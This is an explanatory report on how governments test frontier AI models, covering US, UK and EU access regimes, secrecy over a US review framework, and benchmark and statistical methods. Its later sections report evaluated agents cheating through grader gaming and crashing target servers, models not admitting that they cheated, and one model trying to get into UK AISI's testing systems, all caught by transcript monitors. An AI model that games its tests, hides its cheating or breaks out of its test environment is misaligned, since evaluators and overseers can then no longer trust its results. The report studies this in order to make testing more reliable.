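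The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep their powers under other laws. The government used one of those powers the same month to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that the government has other ways to restrict it. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the order as "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which seems accurate.

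### The British and European routes

Britain's arrangement is voluntary too. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI was getting access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute appears to use this access well. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so their absence from these documents is only weak evidence that the American tests don't produce results.

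Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, and by August the government had still made no commitment, eWEEK reported. The July incidents gave supporters of a law a new argument, but also exposed a difficulty in drafting one. The agents' behaviour depended on the tools and internet access that came with the model, so a law that required companies to submit "the model" could leave those out and miss much of the danger.

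UK AISI's loss of access to new American models for 17 days in September, reportedly at the White House's request, is a stronger argument for a statute. It showed that a voluntary arrangement with foreign companies can end because of a decision by another government. But a legal duty would not have fully solved that problem, because American developers would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government, and Britain's main threat would have been to keep their products off its market. A statute could also lead companies that now volunteer more to hand over only the legal minimum. Its effect would depend heavily on how Parliament wrote the duty.

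Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent. It can do this if the documents it has demanded are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can fine a provider that refuses.

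As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission using this power, which it has had since August. It may still have tested models, because the AI Office prefers to start with private talks, and a company that knows the Commission can compel access may grant it quietly. The Act also doesn't set up a routine check before release. The Commission needs grounds for each evaluation, whereas UK AISI routinely tests leading models when their developers cooperate.

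### Limits on CAISI's reports

The public learns nothing from government access to models if the testers can't publish their findings. On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, the instruction came amid worries that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it. The Gizmodo article also describes a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

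Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on its findings. CAISI published an assessment in July, so the pause was not complete. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

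### The withheld framework

The dispute grew when the administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the administration had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. Officials went over the framework with a handful of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said officials had decided not to publish it and to give details only to participating companies.

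Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against concentrated presidential power, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public request federal records. It sued on 1 September. The first release ran to 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly everything of substance redacted. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework itself, its legal basis, the list of trusted partners and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

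On 30 October the government refused that as well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter in detail. Officials found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and claimed they could not release any part of them, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality, and legal protections for presidential and internal advice. No court ruling on these grounds had become public by early November.

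The government had to list the records it was withholding. They include the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI developers that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May as the record on legal authority.

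### The arguments over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. If the benchmark's questions leaked into training data, the scores would lose much of their meaning. Attackers could learn from detailed results which model is best at breaking into which kind of system. If the threshold were published, a developer might tune a model to score just below it. Companies will also share unreleased products more freely with officials who keep them confidential. The government says it drew up its lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

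These reasons apply to questions, scores and customers, but they are much weaker for the procedure, such as who can apply, how long a review lasts and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. The president published part of that procedure in the executive order. UK AISI published findings on Mythos within six days of its announcement, which suggests that testers can report on a dangerous model without explaining how to misuse it. When Semafor asked in August why the White House was keeping the framework private, the White House did not explain.

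Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary scheme, because companies can't sensibly volunteer to follow rules they haven't read. Semafor reported that some in the industry feared firms left out of the briefing would not opt in. The developers who got a preview were mostly large, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that those who release open models were largely left out. If one of them built a model with strong hacking abilities, it would have the least guidance about the review, even though review matters most for open models because they can't be recalled after release.

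Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes critics with opposite views on regulation who agreed that the rules should not be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

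Protect Democracy's main concern is favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products, and that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies that resisted it. The first claim goes further than the order, which gives officials no power to block a release. But officials could still favour one company by reviewing its model faster or clearing more of its customers for early access, and a rival could not prove this without published criteria.

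Mistakes are also harder to catch because the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. It names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the research company MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

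The proposal would add time and cost to a review that has at most 30 days, although the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. Those contracts pose a harder problem, because they make the centres more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors one of the four centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such an assessor could catch a badly designed test but might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the whole approach was wrong. Its reports would presumably also stay classified. The federation's other recommendation, that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, would help outsiders more directly, because a hospital or water company could see what it must do to qualify for early access.

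## Testing a capability claim, step by step

According to DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both results can be right because they come from different tests. CAISI's account is detailed enough to show how a government test was done, from the choice of benchmarks to the margin of error, and why the two results differed.

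### Choosing the tests in advance

A tester who runs 30 benchmarks can make most models look strong or weak by choosing which nine to publish. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select any of them for their results. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Committing early helps only if the tests suit the question. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide starts with the purpose of the test and the choice of benchmark, then covers running the test and reporting the result. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test, build or use AI systems.

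Ten governments, including those of the US and UK, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The paper advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure, then write down what each candidate benchmark measures and how that relates to the ability. It also advises them to read some of the questions themselves and check whether the best models already score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. NIST's example of a mismatch between a claim and a measurement is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems.

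### Setting up the model

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including those for the randomness and maximum length of answers, and let the model reason for as long as its design allows. If a tester uses other settings, the developer can blame a poor result on those settings.

CAISI then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions called GPQA-Diamond. A score far below DeepSeek's would have pointed to a mistake in the set-up. This check is easy to run and any tester can copy it, but it covers only questions with a single answer. In several of CAISI's other tests, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and a multiple-choice exam would not reveal a fault in the agent software. Reproducing one of the developer's agent scores as well would be a stronger check.

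For the agent tests, CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Output tokens count toward the budget in full, distinct input tokens at 23 percent, and total input tokens at 2 percent. For example, an agent might write 200,000 tokens and read 500,000 distinct ones, but process 10 million input tokens in total because it rereads its notes at every step. It would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, slightly over the budget of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The budget for the other two agent tests was 1 million.

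Testing all models under the same conditions makes a ranking fairer but can understate what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows testers to adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to know the most it can do. For example, when CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and budgets. A low score in CAISI's tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better elsewhere.

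The July 2026 incidents at UK AISI showed that testers also need to contain and monitor the agents they test, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends.

### The tests behind the gap

The table gives CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, for one of the models it matches according to DeepSeek's figures, and for the strongest American model in the comparison.

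| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |
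| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined rating | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

DeepSeek's claim holds up well in maths and science, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests and trailed by one point on the fifth. Most of its deficit comes from three other tests, where it trailed by 14 to 17 points. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. DeepSeek's report included none of these three tests.

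V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which are both held out. This suggests that contamination may have lifted its scores on public tests. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The hacking score is somewhat uncertain, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the full result statistically.

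The type of task also seems to matter. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 93.1 percent on SMT 2025, a math test, compared with 91.8 percent for GPT-5. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. A developer that publishes only accurate scores can still mislead readers by leaving out the tasks its model does worst.

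### Turning the scores into one rating

GPT-5 isn't in the table. CAISI placed V4 Pro beside it by combining the scores of many models into a single rating for each. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

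pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so CAISI estimated the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This gives a high difficulty to tasks that most models fail and a high ability to models that solve more of the same tasks than other models do.

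The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). A model's odds of success on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger model's odds are ten times the weaker model's. The ratio for any gap is therefore 10^(gap/400).

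GPT-5.5's rating of 1260 is 460 points above V4 Pro's 800. Since 460/400 is 1.15 and 10^1.15 is about 14, GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. That does not mean it solves 14 times as many tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Opus 4.6, at 999, has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The same gap in ability produces a large difference in scores on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones. Every model in the table scored at least 92 percent on the three maths tests, so those tests do little to separate them.

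CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well, but a single ability score can't describe a model with uneven strengths. The ratings imply that Opus 4.6 has better odds than V4 Pro on every task, yet V4 Pro did slightly better on all three maths tests. The ratings also depend on CAISI's choice to weight the five fields equally, which makes ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, count for about as much as the three maths tests together. Different weights could have moved V4 Pro closer to Opus 4.6 or further away. An agency that wants a model for one kind of work should check the scores for that work before looking at the overall rating.

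### How certain the result is

CAISI gives 95 percent margins of ±28 points for both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. GPT-5.5's odds are then between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 almost certainly did better on these tests. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model rated 749 ± 46, is 51 points with a margin of about 54, so those two models could be equally able.

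These margins don't show what the results would have been with other benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a February 2026 report, AI 800-3, that addresses a related problem within a single benchmark. The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions.

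Suppose a model sits a 30-question test many times and always gets the same 27 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 90 percent, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all similar questions, is less certain because the 30 questions are only a small sample of them. The standard error for generalised accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 79 percent to nearly 100. A clear difference between two models' benchmark scores therefore may not be good evidence that one is better at the subject. An official who wants to know how well a model handles the subject needs generalised accuracy, and should ask which of the two accuracies a supplier's margin of error describes.

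NIST also tested generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as CAISI's rating does. Using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it found that the method often gave narrower margins than simple averages but required more assumptions. The method can also reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83 percent on both table-reading and logical-fallacy tasks, but their answers to repeated questions were less consistent on the fallacy tasks. Princeton University researchers made a similar point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that evaluators using the January guide must measure reliability as well as accuracy. Consistency may matter more than a few points of average score to an agency that will ask a model the same kind of question thousands of times.

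### Objections to private tests

CAISI both wrote and scored PortBench, and outsiders can't inspect the test for badly written tasks or scoring errors. In May, CAISI promised to describe it in detail later, but its July report on Z.ai's model still described PortBench in only a few lines. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the government should check powerful models against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor set up CAISI and now runs a company, Axiomatic AI.

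Publishing the questions would make them easier to check but would risk contamination. CAISI's mixture of tests is a reasonable compromise. The ARC Prize Foundation supplies the private ARC-AGI-2 questions, so CAISI did not write both held-out tests, and the public hacking test supports the same conclusion. NIST has since done more to separate writing tests from running them. Under a programme launched in July 2026, outside researchers can contribute test data that developers never see, and NIST runs leading models on it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. CAISI could also publish a few sample PortBench tasks and release the rest when it retires the test.

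Trust matters more here because CAISI's political superiors have a stake in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on the centre's first DeepSeek tests in September 2025, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which is the right protection against pressure to find such results, but its V4 Pro report does not cite a dated public record of that commitment. Publishing a list of benchmarks before the test would let anyone confirm it. The report also has a chart that shows only tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The full table is a better guide because it includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well.

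### Objections to the cost comparison

CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In 2025, it had found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The V4 Pro result counts against the idea that CAISI publishes only bad news about Chinese models.

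The comparison depends heavily on how CAISI chose the American model. CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison is therefore useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an American model can do a similar job for less. It doesn't show how much someone would save by choosing V4 Pro over Opus 4.6, even though DeepSeek's figures suggest that comparison. Price per token can also mislead, because a model with more expensive tokens may need far fewer of them to finish a task.

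CAISI counted costs only for tasks that both models solved. This compares the models on the same tasks but leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. CAISI excluded PortBench because its cost method couldn't handle that benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The cost result therefore doesn't cover two of the three tests that did most to put V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6. A buyer should repeat the calculation with its own tasks and current prices.

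### Company claims beside government findings

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026. The assessment's format is more useful to officials than the V4 Pro report's because it puts the company's claim on each subject next to the government's result. It also shows where the company made no claim.

| Subject | Z.ai's claim | CAISI's finding |
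|---|---|---|
| Coding | Strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks | Probably true, if "coding" includes hacking tasks |
| Comparison with Anthropic's models | Roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use | Significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
| Hacking | No results published | Similar to Opus 4.6, and probably the best open-weight model at its release |
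| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | No results published | Public attacks never succeeded; weaker than American models against tailored ones |
| Safeguards | No results published | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build an exploit in ten agent tasks |

The second row shows how much the choice of test matters. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent, 4 points below Opus 4.6's score in April. On the private PortBench, it scored 42 percent, 18 points below Opus 4.6's score. V4 Pro's results on the two tests show the same pattern.

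The two reports express error differently. GLM-5.2's PortBench score is 41.7 ± 4.5, where 4.5 is one standard error, while V4 Pro's rating has 95 percent margins, which are about twice as wide as a standard error. Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0 on PortBench. Its 19-point lead over GLM-5.2 has a 95 percent margin of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. V4 Pro's score of 43.8 ± 5.4 is too close to GLM-5.2's to show which of the two is better.

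CAISI measured the American models' ability with the developers' external filters switched off and tested their safeguards with the filters on. The models' trained refusals stayed in place throughout, so some capability scores may still be too low. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed form that Z.ai appears to use. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not seriously reduced the model's performance.

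Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Its earlier figure for the Chinese lag was eight months, but it had changed the tests in between. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added a test of building exploits from known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. A Mozilla report later put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Officials can only compare two such figures if the tests behind them are the same.

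CAISI's next published test gave readers less information. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Moonshot model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. Without the names, nobody else can repeat the comparison or work out how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

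### When no benchmark fits

Many official uses of AI have no ready-made benchmark. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that need to build their own test. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The four-stage method starts from what the organisation wants to find out and produces "Events" and "Tools" that collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

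A benefits office with a new chatbot might choose the correctness of the chatbot's advice as one Block. The Event could be a session in which staff put 200 past enquiries to the chatbot, and the Tool could be a marking sheet based on the decisions the office actually made. The result would be better evidence of the chatbot's value to that office than any GPQA-Diamond score. But it would be weak evidence of how the chatbot would do in a hospital, and the office couldn't easily compare it with results elsewhere.

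The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Corporate Compliance Insights concludes that a "pass" matters less than whether the organisation designed the test to answer its own question. Goodhart's law also applies to homemade tests if the supplier learns the 200 enquiries in advance.

### Measuring uplift

Researchers measure uplift, or how much a model helps people with a task, with an experiment similar to a drug trial. They randomly assign people to a group that has the model or a group that has only ordinary resources, such as web search, and give everyone the same task. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' success rates estimates uplift.

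These trials need many people. If 20 percent of 50 participants succeed without the model and 30 percent of another 50 succeed with it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take roughly 570 people in each group, which is hardly practical for laboratory work. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. Some practitioners are developing shared libraries of tasks and keeping fixed versions of the test systems, which would make separate studies easier to compare.

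The results also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 trial by Active Site, AI models did not improve novices' laboratory work as expected. One explanation was that such work depends on practical skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. That doesn't prove novices would now succeed, but officials shouldn't treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

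Question sets are a cheaper substitute for trials with novices. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale holds back the data. Accuracy was around 50 percent across about 30 models, and the best models reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale hoped to learn how much the models could help a novice, but a test without novices can only show how often the answers are right. DualChem is most useful for deciding which models deserve a full trial. Scale also hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial reason to present this one as a success.

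The US government has not settled on its own method for these trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft of guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

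## When test results mislead

A government laboratory can follow good testing practice and still get the wrong answer. Leaked questions and cheating make a model look more capable than it is, while a small computing budget makes it look less capable. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Two competent laboratories can also report different results for the same model because they measured it differently.

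### Contamination

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so published test questions can leak into the training data by accident. Even a small leak can raise a score noticeably. Suppose a model could solve half the questions on a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 percent. A rival with the same ability and no leaked questions in its training data will score 50 percent, and the 10-point gap will disappear on new questions.

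The usual sign of contamination is a drop in the score when testers switch to questions the model can't have seen. The new questions may also be harder, so testers need to check whether one model's score drops further than others'. DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed this larger drop on CAISI's private software test, although that test also used a different kind of task. A cleaner method is to write new questions to the same specification as the old ones.

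A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. NIST cites the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, scores fell by about 15 percent. Testers can prevent this by restricting internet access, but they can't easily remove an answer that a model has memorised.

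NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a July 2026 programme, addresses the problem of memorised questions by testing models on outside researchers' data. Developers have no access to the data, so they can't train on them (NIST, 2026). They submit their models to NIST, which tests them all on the same data, scores them the same way and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The first three tasks involve interpreting images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret.

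The service is still very small. It started with results from a single model, though NIST foresees hundreds of tests in its road map. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so a good score on genomics images is weak evidence of how well a model would work as a chatbot for a benefits office. That office might gain more by supplying its own past cases as a dataset, if NIST accepts them.

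Sequestered data can also become a less reliable test with repeated use. A developer that submits many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best will gradually fit its model to the test, even without seeing the questions. NIST can limit this by replacing the data from time to time or restricting repeat submissions.

### Cheating on the task

Agents can pass a test in ways it was not meant to allow. NIST describes two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In "grader gaming", it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks that its program was supposed to pass.

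In late 2025, CAISI reported that it had used an AI tool that reads transcripts to search its old test logs for cheating. On an internal hacking benchmark, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of the logs. They crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. On two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified, the rate for each type of cheating was 0.3 percent or less.

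UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts attempts as well as successes. The tasks required models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. A second AI model, the monitor, read each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and flagged actions that went outside the limits. Staff refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the rates are minimums. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but every model tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

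| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

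Many attempts to cheat fail or get caught, so the British rates don't mean that 8 to 14 percent of the successes were false. UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. But cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Cheating can also threaten the tester's security. When a configuration mistake made one of UK AISI's tasks impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's testing systems from outside and set off a security alert.

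The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no clear link and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found that more capable models generally did cheat more, but on tasks the researchers had made impossible to pass without cheating. The findings may differ because a stronger model has less need to cheat on a task it can solve, but is better at finding a loophole in one it can't.

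Testers can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. In the British study, models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too. Testers therefore have to review what the agent did, which takes time. CAISI also recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules in the task and agreeing which tools agents may use on each benchmark. When testers find cheating, the fairest response is to close the loophole and rerun the task, because counting the run as a failure may underrate a model that could have succeeded honestly.

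### Budgets that are too small

Agents use a lot of computing power, so testers limit how long they can work, often by capping the number of tokens. UK AISI says these caps used to make little difference because many models quickly got stuck. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer, so a model may fail a test only because it ran out of tokens. This makes models look less capable than they are, and the effect is largest for the newest models and the longest tasks.

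UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the effect with an "80 percent time horizon", the length of task a model has an 80 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On the institute's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For around 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens. With a budget below 30 million, no model completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

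The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60 percent steeper. As a rough illustration, that increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months. A government that scheduled its reviews by the slower estimate could find them out of date.

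More computing power raises scores more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger computing budgets than testers normally use. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gain was 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and was also small on two software tests, where the usual budgets are already large.

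A score that is still rising when the test stops is a sign that the budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at that point as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score at a given budget and the cap is the largest budget in the test. If a model scores 60 percent with 5 million tokens and 62 percent with 10 million, g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in budget. The researchers treat anything below 1 point as levelling off. By this measure, all ten models that took UK AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

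A test can also overstate what a model will do in practice by giving it feedback it wouldn't get there. In half the runs in the main experiment, the model learned whether each answer was right and could try again if it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, but much less so for a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis and has no answer key.

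UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a useful answer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Officials who can't test at every budget should choose one that fits the user they are worried about, such as a large budget for a well-funded group or a small one for a person with little money.

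### Models that recognise a test

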